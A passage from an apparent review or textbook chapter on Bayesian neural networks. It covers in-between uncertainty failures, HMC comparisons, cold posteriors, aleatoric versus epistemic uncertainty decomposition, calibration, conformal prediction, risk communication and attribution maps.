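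### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

Suppose a dataset has two clusters of points with a gap between them. A sensible model should be less sure in the gap. Foong and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer often cannot be, if its approximate posterior is mean-field or dropout. For fixed input weights, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x)) = \sum_{h} \mathrm{Var}(v_h)\,\max(a_h \cdot x + b_h, 0)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c).$$

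Each term is a convex function of $x$, so the sum can't rise above the straight line joining its values at any two points. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms, some of them negative, which could let the sum rise above that line. Dropout leaves the input weights fixed, so the variance in the gap never exceeds the larger of the variances at the two ends. Mean-field also randomises the input weights, so its limit is the sum of the two variances, and this limit holds only on certain lines, such as those through the origin. A better optimiser or prior can't remove either limit.

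The exact posterior does not seem to share the defect. On a two-cluster dataset, Foong and colleagues compared the approximations with a network of 50 hidden units sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a slow but asymptotically exact method) and with the Gaussian process that the network approaches at infinite width. These two references were almost indistinguishable and markedly less certain in the gap between the clusters, where mean-field and dropout were as confident as they were at the data.

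Depth helps in principle, because with two hidden layers some mean-field or dropout distribution can match any continuous mean and variance function. In the experiments, however, training didn't find such a distribution, and both methods were often overconfident by a factor of ten in the gap between clusters of data. Training even lost the extra uncertainty when it started from a distribution that already had it. By contrast, in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units did become less certain between clusters, though not as much as under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. According to *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), a linearised version of the decades-old Laplace approximation does far better than mean-field between clusters.

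This defect can lead a model to choose poor training data. Foong and colleagues let each model choose its own training points from a dataset of 11,934 records on naval propulsion, always taking the point with the highest predictive variance. After 50 choices, the Gaussian process had a test error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choices. A mean-field network with one hidden layer had an error of 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choices and about 1 for always predicting zero. The network had repeatedly picked points on the outside of the dataset and took none from whole clusters near the middle. With four hidden layers, its choices were about as good as random ones. The 2026 regression result relates to a second problem that Foong and colleagues noticed, which is that both approximations were somewhat underconfident at the clusters themselves.

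### Ensembles and samplers

A *deep ensemble* is a set of separately trained networks, with no distribution fitted over their weights. The networks reach several peaks of the posterior but don't show the spread around each one, and they all count equally, whatever their posterior probability.

*Stochastic-gradient sampling* turns training itself into a random walk through weight space. With $U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$, the simplest version, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeats the step

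$$w_{t+1} = w_t - h\,\nabla \tilde{U}(w_t) + \sqrt{2h}\;\xi_t ,$$

where $h$ is the step size, $\xi_t$ is standard normal noise, and $\nabla\tilde{U}$ estimates the gradient from a small batch of the data. With exact gradients and infinitesimal steps, the walk would visit settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Small batches and finite steps each introduce an error, and these samplers usually skip the test that would correct it.

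*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the surface $U$. It follows the particle for many steps using the whole dataset, then applies a test that accepts or rejects the end point to cancel the numerical error. If run forever, it would sample from the exact posterior.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on networks of a practical design to find out what less computationally demanding methods miss. Their main image model was a 20-layer classifier trained on 40,960 small photographs in ten classes from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They used 512 specialised processors. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and the 720 samples they kept took as much computation as over 60 million ordinary passes through the data. They then compared each method's predictions with those from HMC using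 two measures. Agreement is the share of test images given the same top class, and total variation is the average share of probability placed on different classes.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one run against the other two) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
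| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

Mean-field is the worst of the approximations, and picks a different class from HMC on about one image in nine. The ensemble is about as close as SGLD. (The paper's text puts ensembles ahead of SGLD on total variation, but its own figures put them slightly behind.)

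In the last column, HMC was the least accurate method on images with added noise, blur and similar damage, and the approximations that differ from it did better. A better posterior therefore does not necessarily mean a safer model. Judging BNNs by the robustness of a mean-field network would mistakenly attribute a property of the approximation to the posterior.

HMC is only a reference, because we cannot prove that a finite run has explored the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between separate runs with the variation within each run. The two nearly matched for 91% of the predicted probabilities but differed greatly for some weights, as expected from weight symmetries. The evidence that HMC worked is therefore decent for the predictions but poor for the weights.

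Newer samplers are mostly designed to be faster. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) starts its sampler from an ordinarily trained network, because on larger models the sampler was slow to reach regions of probable weights. The paper also flattens the likelihood and acknowledges that the samples no longer come from the true posterior.

### Posteriors that predict better when sharpened

Changing the target in the opposite direction has caused more argument. A temperature $T$ turns the posterior into

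$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

This is the ordinary posterior when $T = 1$. Lowering $T$ to $0.1$ counts every observation ten times and raises the prior to the tenth power, which sharpens it. If the model is right and the inference is exact, this overcounting shouldn't help on average.

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that lowering the posterior's temperature $T$ below 1 greatly improved predictions. They used stochastic-gradient sampling on a 20-layer image classifier and on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. At $T = 1$, both predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. The image classifier improved markedly below $T = 0.1$ and was still better at 0.0001 than at 1, while the review classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2.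 Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler with new diagnostics, judged it accurate, and asked why anyone would want to approximate a posterior more closely if it predicts badly. They also found that many earlier papers had used low temperatures, at least one of them because of a programming mistake.

Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' own code. HMC on the film reviews was most accurate at $T = 1$. Augmentation doesn't fit neatly into the likelihood, and since it adds information, some overcounting of the data may even be reasonable.

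That explanation is convincing for the image classifier, but it can't be the only one. Odgers and colleagues get the same effect in linear regression with the right prior, the right likelihood and no augmentation, only because mean-field overstates the variance near the data. In the floor-area example, a temperature of 101/201, or about 0.5, gives exactly the right variance for ordinary houses. But it also halves the variance for the house with the typing error, and that variance was already a hundred times too small. So a temperature tuned on familiar cases can make the model's uncertainty estimates worse on unfamiliar ones.

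Low temperatures remain in use. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports better performance at lower temperatures for Bayesian agents learning simplified Atari games. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) tests its sampler with and without data augmentation. With augmentation, it sets the temperature to 0.01, which amounts to counting each observation a hundred times. Interpreting such a model's uncertainty therefore requires knowing the temperature as well as the prior and the data.

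### Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian

Laurent and colleagues compared the approximations in weight space, again using 1,000 independently trained networks as a stand-in for the posterior. They measured the distance between these networks and 100 samples from each method. On CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes), the distance was 4.5 for dropout, 5.7 for Laplace and 9.0 for mean-field when each method was built around one trained network. Repeating each method around ten trained networks reduced the distances to 0.7, 0.6 and 6.1, while deep ensembles had a distance of 0.0.

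The ensemble's distance of zero seems to follow from how the reference was made, since both are sets of independently trained networks. The comparison does show that covering several peaks matters, but it can't show that ensembles match the posterior. A small distance also doesn't guarantee good predictions. On a harder image dataset, the Laplace approximation around ten networks had the smallest distance after ensembles, at 0.5, but its accuracy was 34%, compared with 65% for the ensemble.

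The argument for calling ensembles Bayesian is based on their predictions. Izmailov and colleagues point out that an ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than those of mean-field variational inference, which is generally accepted as Bayesian. On this view, a method is Bayesian if it approximates the average over the posterior.

Linear regression suggests a reason to doubt ensembles. Its training criterion has one lowest point, so every member of an ensemble of regressions ends up with the same coefficients, and their disagreement is zero at every input. In the earlier example with 25 observations, the exact posterior variance at $x = 10$ is 1.04 before noise, but an ensemble would give zero. Ensemble members disagree only when training can end at different points, and those points need not reflect how little data there is.

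Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give an account of deep ensembles that needs no posterior. They start from the bootstrap, which refits a model to randomly reweighted versions of the dataset, and prove that with enough data its spread matches the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty. They then split the bootstrap's uncertainty into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to random initialization and other randomness in training, and ensembles capture only the second part.

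In four classification tasks, the uncertainty due to data was 0.21 to 0.55 times the uncertainty due to training. Ensembles captured 83% to 94% of the uncertainty due to training and ranked test cases in much the same order. Dividing these figures suggests that an ensemble captures roughly 54% to 78% of the total. The share was lowest for the smallest dataset, which had 900 training images of skin lesions. A user would probably most want to know about uncertainty from limited data in a case like this.

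This explains why ensembles work, but it doesn't make them samples from a posterior. The proof linking them to Bayesian uncertainty assumes identifiable parameters and a correct model, and Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. Ensembles seem better described as a good approximation to Bayesian predictions in some networks than as Bayesian inference.

### How large the networks are

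Izmailov and colleagues sampled a 20-layer network of a kind whose standard version has about 270,000 weights. Approximations that need less computation have been applied to larger networks. Laurent and colleagues applied most of theirs to an 18-layer design with about 11 million weights, though they give no mean-field result for it on their hardest dataset. The largest model whose size Jain and Bates state in their experiments is a small language model that sorts news articles and has 14.5 million weights.

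Modern networks can have billions of weights. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write that the computational demands of inference have largely confined Bayesian neural networks to small problems, and describe several ways of making only part of a larger model Bayesian. One adds random low-rank perturbations to a network whose main weights are fixed. Others put distributions on adapters, the small sets of extra weights used to fine-tune a pretrained model, or attach uncertainty to the output layer alone. All of these methods treat the remaining weights as known exactly, so the reported uncertainty excludes any doubt about them.

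Toure and Stephens avoid fixed weights by writing each weight matrix as a product of two thin ones, $W = AB^{\top}$, and learning distributions for $A$ and $B$ from the start. Mean-field inference on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix needs two million numbers, while factors of rank 15 need 60,000. The weights in $W$ then vary together, unlike in ordinary mean-field inference. However, the approximate posterior gives zero probability to every matrix of rank above 15, regardless of the data.

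## What a reported uncertainty tells the reader

A doctor who uses a Bayesian neural network sees a prediction, such as a 30% risk of cancer, and some measure of how far the sampled networks disagree about it, but rarely sees the weights or the approximation behind them. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argue in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that reporting this uncertainty is a way of making a model transparent.

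Bhatt and colleagues argue that a person can follow the explanation of a model's output and still be unable to tell whether the output is wrong, or whether the model had enough data to produce it. Uncertainty estimates address this directly. In their main example, a model screens patients for breast cancer, and its training data contain few young patients. If the model reported high epistemic uncertainty for young patients, its developers would notice the gap and could collect more data. A doctor could rely on the confident predictions and check the others more closely. Bhatt and colleagues add that the estimates must be calibrated and that people must understand them. They write that a model with miscalibrated uncertainty can't be transparent, because its estimates are false information.

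This is a good case for reporting uncertainty, but it uses "transparency" for anything that reveals a model's behaviour to the people concerned. Reporting uncertainty doesn't make a model transparent in Lipton's sense, because the uncertainty is another output of the same unreadable weights. Suppose the screening model gives two patients a 30% risk with the same large uncertainty. One has a combination of test results that was rare in the training data, and the other has a mistyped age. The doctor should respond differently to the two, but can't tell from the numbers which patient is which. Bhatt and colleagues present uncertainty as a complement to explanations, and mention separate methods for finding which inputs caused it.

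### Splitting the total in two

The reader can recover part of the "why" if the software splits the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For a classifier, the usual measure of total uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k ,$$

which is 0 bits when one class is certain and 1 bit for an even chance between two classes. Let $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(S)}$ be the class probabilities from $S$ sampled networks and $\bar{p}$ their average. Then

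$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H(p^{(s)})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H(p^{(s)})}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, which is the uncertainty we would expect to remain if we knew which network was right. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, and it grows as the networks disagree more.

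For a numerical outcome, the same idea works with variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{E_w[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w(E[y \mid x, w])}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

In the Bayesian regression with 25 observations, the variance of 2.04 at $x = 10$ was also a sum of two parts, 1 from noise and 1.04 from uncertainty about the line.

Two patients can have the same average predicted probability of disease, 0.5, but different epistemic uncertainty. Suppose every sampled network outputs 0.5 for the first patient. The total entropy is 1 bit and each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0. For the second patient, half the networks output 1 and half output 0. The total is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is 0, so the epistemic part is 1 bit. A reader who sees only "50%" on a screen can't tell whether every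 network gives even odds or every network is certain and half of them are wrong.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, illustrate why the source of a classifier's uncertainty matters. If the classifier is unsure because an object is unfamiliar, the system should ask a human, who may recognise it. If the object is hidden from view, asking a human is pointless and someone should take a new picture.

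### Whether the parts deserve their names

The entropy formula is less convincing for a third patient, whose networks' outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the usual Bayesian way to represent knowing nothing about a probability. The average is again 0.5 and the total uncertainty 1 bit, but the formula assigns 0.72 bits to aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 to epistemic. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when there is no data. The formula instead gives its highest value to the patient for whom half the networks output 1 and half output 0, although that pattern rules out every probability in between and so contains more information. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance.

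They also doubt that the aleatoric and epistemic parts should add up to the total uncertainty. Before any data arrive, the total and the epistemic part should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting the epistemic part from the total leaves nothing for the aleatoric part, even when the outcome is noisy. So the aleatoric figure from a finite dataset is only an estimate, and its error depends on how much the model still has to learn.

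Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Moving an even spread of width 0.4 from a centre of 0.5 to 0.65 raises the epistemic part only from 0.039 to 0.043 bits, though arguably it shouldn't change at all. The paper prints 0.04 and 0.08, but the second figure seems to be an error. The variance formula gives 0.013 in both places, so anyone bothered by the change can use variances. Wimmer and colleagues also seem to be mistaken in stating that the epistemic part can violate the rule that it should never fall when the outputs spread out around the same average. Entropy is concave, so spreading the outputs this way lowers the networks' average entropy and leaves the total unchanged. The epistemic part is the difference between the two, so it can only increase. Their example changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the rule.

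Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think the problem goes beyond the choice of formula, because researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the noise in the training data, the noise in the evaluation data, the average entropy of the sampled networks and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. The average entropy is only an estimate of that remaining uncertainty, and it can be far off. For example, if half the samples from an untrained network with small random weights output 0.45 and half output 0.55, the formula gives 0.993 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.007 bits of epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that data would hardly help. But if the task were telling cats from dogs, a few thousand photographs would remove most of the uncertainty.

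The term "epistemic" is just as ambiguous. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty in the predictions and others in the weights. Rügamer defends a measure on the weights because it stays positive even after the data have determined the function.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision the prediction will support. They define uncertainty as the loss a person should expect, by the model's own probabilities, from the best available action. Epistemic uncertainty is then the amount by which new data should reduce that loss. With squared error as the loss, uncertainty is the variance, and with logarithmic loss it is the entropy. Other losses give quite different results. Bhatt and colleagues suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the best action at a 50% risk is to report cancer, with an expected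 loss of 0.5. At a 1% risk, reporting cancer is still slightly better than not reporting it (0.99 against 1), so the expected loss is 0.99. By this measure, the patient at 1% is about twice as uncertain a case as the patient at 50%, whereas the entropy is 0.08 bits at 1% and 1 bit at 50%. Two hospitals that weigh these errors differently might reasonably want different uncertainty figures from the same model.

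All of these quantities are computed from the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat evaluation against real outcomes separately. A later reply, *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), adds it to the measure as a bias term. Both approaches require outcomes from outside the model.

Aleatoric uncertainty is "irreducible" only for the inputs that were recorded, so the split between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on which inputs someone chose to record. *JUCAL* (2026), which is about calibrating both kinds together, points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a diagnosis that is a toss-up given age and blood pressure may become more certain with a biopsy.

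Ordinary training data may not contain the information needed to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns each of a thousand scans a 0.5 probability of being positive, and 500 are labelled positive. Each scan may be so ambiguous that an expert is equally likely to give either label, or half may be clearly positive and half clearly negative, with the model unable to distinguish them. With one label per scan, these situations look the same. With two independent labels per scan, the labels would disagree on about half the scans in the first situation and on none in the second. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proposes training a model to predict pairs of labels and checking whether its prediction for the second changes when it is given the first, which would indicate epistemic uncertainty. Without such pairs, the paper argues, no model can learn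 to report its epistemic uncertainty unless the modeller makes assumptions about how the data arose. A BNN makes those assumptions through its prior and likelihood.

### What happens when researchers measure the two parts

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and tested most of them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution that the entropy formula can split into noise and lack of knowledge. For all twelve, the two parts had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99, so sorting the photographs by either part would put them in much the same order.

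De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation alone proves nothing. If blurry photographs are also rare in the training data, correct estimates of the two uncertainties have to rise together. That is true, but Mucsányi and colleagues had already allowed for it. They used disagreement between human annotators as a stand-in for true aleatoric uncertainty and estimated that the unavoidable correlation was at most 0.45. They also found two separately built scores, one that tracked unfamiliar images and one that tracked ambiguous images, with a correlation of only 0.15.

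De Jong and colleagues prefer to test uncertainty estimates by changing one source of uncertainty at a time. They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset, which should change only the epistemic estimate, and then shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should change mainly the aleatoric one. No method passed completely. The entropy formula did better than its main alternative, and deep ensembles were among the best networks to use it with. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate behaved as expected but the aleatoric one did not. The two teams disagree about what counts as evidence but agree that current methods don't fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

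A lack of training data also affects aleatoric estimates, but not in a consistent direction. Wimmer and colleagues found that these estimates mostly fell as the training set grew, while de Jong and colleagues found that they usually rose. The training schedule may be responsible, because de Jong and colleagues trained for longer on the smaller datasets, which could make a network very confident about the few examples it has. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the approximation method. Wimmer and colleagues trained models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. A Laplace approximation attributed nearly all the extra uncertainty to the epistemic part, while a deep ensemble's estimates of both parts rose.

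*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reviews evidence that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty makes little difference in practice. Aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones did, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement between annotators about as well as aleatoric ones did. One reason is that networks often produce flatter class probabilities for unfamiliar inputs, which raises the entropy of each network's predictions as well as the disagreement between networks.

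Estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately gives mixed results. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) uses a different method for each, but the rank correlation between them still reached 0.91 in one of its Bayesian models. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports correlations of 0.08 or less for systems that detect objects in video. This is encouraging, but random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric estimate. As further evidence, the paper reports that its epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the detector got larger. But shrinking with a larger model is different from shrinking with more data, and Bickford Smith and colleagues criticize this kind of ambiguity.

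### Which class the model is unsure about

A doctor may care less about the size of the epistemic part than about which diagnoses it involves. Confusion between two harmless conditions is a smaller problem than confusion between a harmless one and a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide the epistemic part among the classes. If $\mu_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over the sampled networks and $\sigma_k^2$ its variance, the contribution of that class is

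$$C_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k} .$$

The formula comes from approximating entropy by a quadratic around the average prediction. The second derivative of entropy with respect to $\mu_k$ is $-1/\mu_k$, and there are no cross terms between classes, so the approximation splits into one term per class. These terms add up to roughly the mutual information in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

Dividing by $\mu_k$ keeps rare classes from being overlooked. Suppose half the networks give a severe disease a probability of 0 and half give it 0.10, while half give a mild disease 0.40 and half give it 0.60. The variance is 0.0025 for the severe disease and 0.01 for the mild one. Judged by variance alone, the per-class measure Sale and colleagues (2024) used in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, the mild disease looks four times as important. The contributions $C_k$ are 0.025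 for the severe disease and 0.010 for the mild one.

Toure and Stephens tried this on 39,970 photographs of the retina, which they sorted into two safe and two serious grades of diabetic eye disease. The model referred its most uncertain images to a human and graded the rest. Toure and Stephens measured the share of the remaining serious cases that it graded as safe. Averaged over every possible number of referrals, that share was 28.5% when referrals were based on the larger $C_k$ of the two serious grades, 43.6% with mutual information and 65.0% with the summed variances of the serious grades. With 20% of images referred, the gap between the first two was smaller, but the model still graded 30.2% of the remaining serious cases as safe using $C_k$ and 33.9% using mutual information.

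The advantage also depended on the choice of approximate posterior. With Monte Carlo dropout in place of variational inference, $C_k$ scored 0.419 and mutual information 0.425. The best result with dropout came from a different score, which measures whether the sampled networks shift probability between safe and serious grades.

The quadratic approximation can fail without warning. For the patient with half the networks at 1 and half at 0, each class contributes 0.25 nats, for a total of 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, but the true figure is 1 bit. Toure and Stephens provide a reliability check based on how skewed the distribution of each class probability is, but both distributions are symmetric here, so the check does not detect the error.

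Their paper also suggests why the two parts are so hard to separate. When they added label noise to networks with full Bayesian training, the epistemic estimate rose by less than 0.05% for every 1% rise in the aleatoric one, but it changed by 0.7% to 2% for the same rise when they froze a pretrained network and made only its last part Bayesian. Mucsányi and colleagues had started from pretrained networks, so some of the correlation they found may come from that choice. But pretrained networks are common in practice, and a user who sees "epistemic: high" usually can't find out how the model was trained.

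### Calibration, and what an average can hide

Calibration is a more modest requirement. It asks only that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of all the patients given a 30% risk, about 30% turn out to have the disease. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ predictions into bins by their stated confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy in bin } b - \text{average confidence in bin } b\,\big| ,$$

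where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$.

Bhatt and colleagues show what goes wrong when uncertainty estimates are poorly calibrated. Suppose a system refers a patient to a doctor whenever its estimated chance of error is above 5%. An underconfident system wastes the doctor's time by referring cases it would have got right, while an overconfident one fails to refer some cases that the doctor should have checked. Bhatt and colleagues also note that calibration is separate from accuracy. If 1% of screened patients have cancer, a model that outputs 1% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which patients have it.

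A model can also have a low calibration error when its confidence is badly wrong for one group of patients. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, each with 90% confidence. For 950 patients of a familiar kind, it is right 92% of the time, or 874 times. For 50 patients unlike those in the training data, it is right 52% of the time, or 26 times. In total, 900 of the 1,000 predictions are correct, so the calibration error is zero, even though the model's confidence is 38 percentage points too high for the unfamiliar patients. At a hospital with equal numbers of both groups, the model's accuracy would be 72%, and its stated confidence would still be 90%.

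Epistemic uncertainty does not reliably catch these cases, although it is meant to. Toure and Stephens trained a network on pictures of clothing and then showed it handwritten Japanese characters. A randomly chosen character had higher mutual information, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, than a randomly chosen item of clothing only 72% of the time (chance would be 50%). Using their summed class contributions instead raised this to 74%. Adult intensive-care patients and newborns were easier to tell apart, at 80% with mutual information and 82% with summed class contributions.

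Detectors built specifically to recognise unfamiliar inputs can also work on only a narrow range of them. The best one in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues had been tuned on images with the same type and degree of damage as the test images, and its advantage disappeared when they increased the damage by one step. The claim that a model "recognises unfamiliar inputs" is therefore of little use without a description of the inputs tested.

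### A guarantee that explains nothing

Conformal prediction turns the output of any trained model into a set of labels, or an interval, that is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a chosen frequency. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage and has set aside 99 patients with known diagnoses. For each patient, it computes a score, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. The 90th lowest score becomes the threshold. For a new patient, the prediction set includes every diagnosis whose score is at or below that threshold. If the new patient comes from the same population, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. The true diagnosis is in the set if its score ranks among the lowest 90, which happens with a probability of at least 90%.

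The proof does not depend on how the model works, so the method applies to a BNN, an ensemble, a linear regression or even random scores. On a problem with ten diagnoses, random scores would give sets of about nine, which would include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time but be almost useless to the doctor. Better estimates make the sets smaller without raising coverage. For example, *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* reports that combining its two estimates made the intervals narrower and kept coverage at 90%.

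The guarantee is also an average over patients, so coverage of 92% for the 950 familiar patients and 52% for the 50 unfamiliar ones would satisfy it. A set that contains only "benign" doesn't mean that this patient has a 90% chance of a benign tumour. The guarantee no longer applies at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

### How people read the numbers

Bhatt and colleagues' second condition was that people understand the estimate, but the evidence they cite is discouraging. In a 2010 survey by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero in the United States and Germany, 20% of participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk, and almost 30% could not do so for 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

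Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but Budescu and colleagues found that members of the public took it to mean around 60%. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) report in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* that people interpreted such statements more accurately when the number appeared next to the word every time than when it was in a separate table.

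People can also interpret equivalent numbers differently. Schneider and colleagues describe a study of personal risk from COVID-19 in which people judged "2% would die" to be more uncertain information than "98% would survive". They recommend giving both figures. People also tend to see a risk as larger when it appears as a frequency (1 in 20) than as a percentage (5%). Bhatt and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that people understand one format better than the other.

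Readers can misinterpret an interval if they don't know whether it includes noise as well as lack of knowledge. In the Bayesian regression at $x = 1$, the 95% interval for the height of the line is ±0.44 because it includes only epistemic uncertainty, while the interval for an individual outcome is ±2.0. Someone who mistakes the first for the second will underestimate the range of outcomes by a factor of more than four. This confusion does occur. Bhatt and colleagues cite experiments by Hofman and colleagues, who found that intervals for an average can mislead people more than intervals for outcomes.

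Some displays make uncertainty easier to read. In a study by Kay and colleagues, people read probabilities more accurately from a plot of a few dots, each standing for a group of cases, than from a smooth density curve. Hullman and colleagues found that people compared two or three uncertain quantities more accurately when they saw an animated series of random draws than when they saw error bars.

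But a reader can understand a reported uncertainty correctly and still make a poor decision. Kale and colleagues found that the best display for judging the size of an effect may not be the best for making a decision about it. Bhatt and colleagues cite a study by Stowers and colleagues in which showing uncertainty to operators of unmanned vehicles improved the joint performance of human and machine, though the experimenters warned that this might not carry over to other tasks. Clinicians in a field study by Yang and colleagues rejected a decision tool that had performed well in the laboratory, partly because they saw little need for it.

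Bhatt and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, to their knowledge, researchers had a limited understanding of how decision-makers use aleatoric as opposed to epistemic uncertainty. The advice to ask a human about an unfamiliar object and to take a new picture of a hidden one works only if the software separates the two kinds of uncertainty correctly and the person looking at the screen knows what each means.

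## Explaining a prediction with a range of explanations

The doctor can't tell from a probability, even a well-calibrated one, which of a patient's features raised the predicted risk. The usual tool for that is *attribution*, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers designed most attribution methods for networks with one fixed set of weights, but a BNN has a distribution over weights, so a single prediction can have many different explanations.

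### Three ways to score the inputs

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope $\partial f / \partial x_j$ discussed earlier, but it can miss a feature that matters. For example, the function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ has a gradient of 0 at $x = 2$, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

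$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha .$$

With $x' = 0$ in the example, half the line has slope 1 and half has slope 0, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. The scores of all the features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls completeness. In a linear regression, each score is $\beta_j(x_j - x'_j)$. But the scores depend on the reference, which somebody has to choose. In the example, a reference of 1.5 would give an attribution of 0.

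*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) works back from the output through the layers. It divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. In a ReLU network, the basic rule, LRP-0, gives each input the score $x_j\, \partial f/\partial x_j$. A common variant, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to the denominator of each division to prevent huge scores when the contributions nearly cancel. For an image, the scores from any of these methods form a heat map.

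### One map for each draw

Bykov and colleagues extend attribution to BNNs by drawing sets of weights from the approximate posterior and computing an attribution map for each. The procedure works with any attribution method and any approximation of the posterior. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of draws, and they found 100 draws were enough for a stable result.

A hundred maps are too many to read, so they need a summary. Suppose ten pixels of an image matter, and each of 100 sampled networks gives a relevance of 1 to just one of them, with ten networks for each pixel. The mean map is then 0.1 at all ten pixels, the same as if every network had given 0.1 to each of the ten.

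Percentiles distinguish these two cases. When each network relies on one pixel, the 5th percentile is 0 and the 95th is 1 at every pixel. When all the networks agree, both percentiles are 0.1. Bykov and colleagues call the map of 5th percentiles the "intersection" and the map of 95th percentiles the "union". A positive value in the intersection map means that the pixel had positive relevance in at least 95% of the draws.

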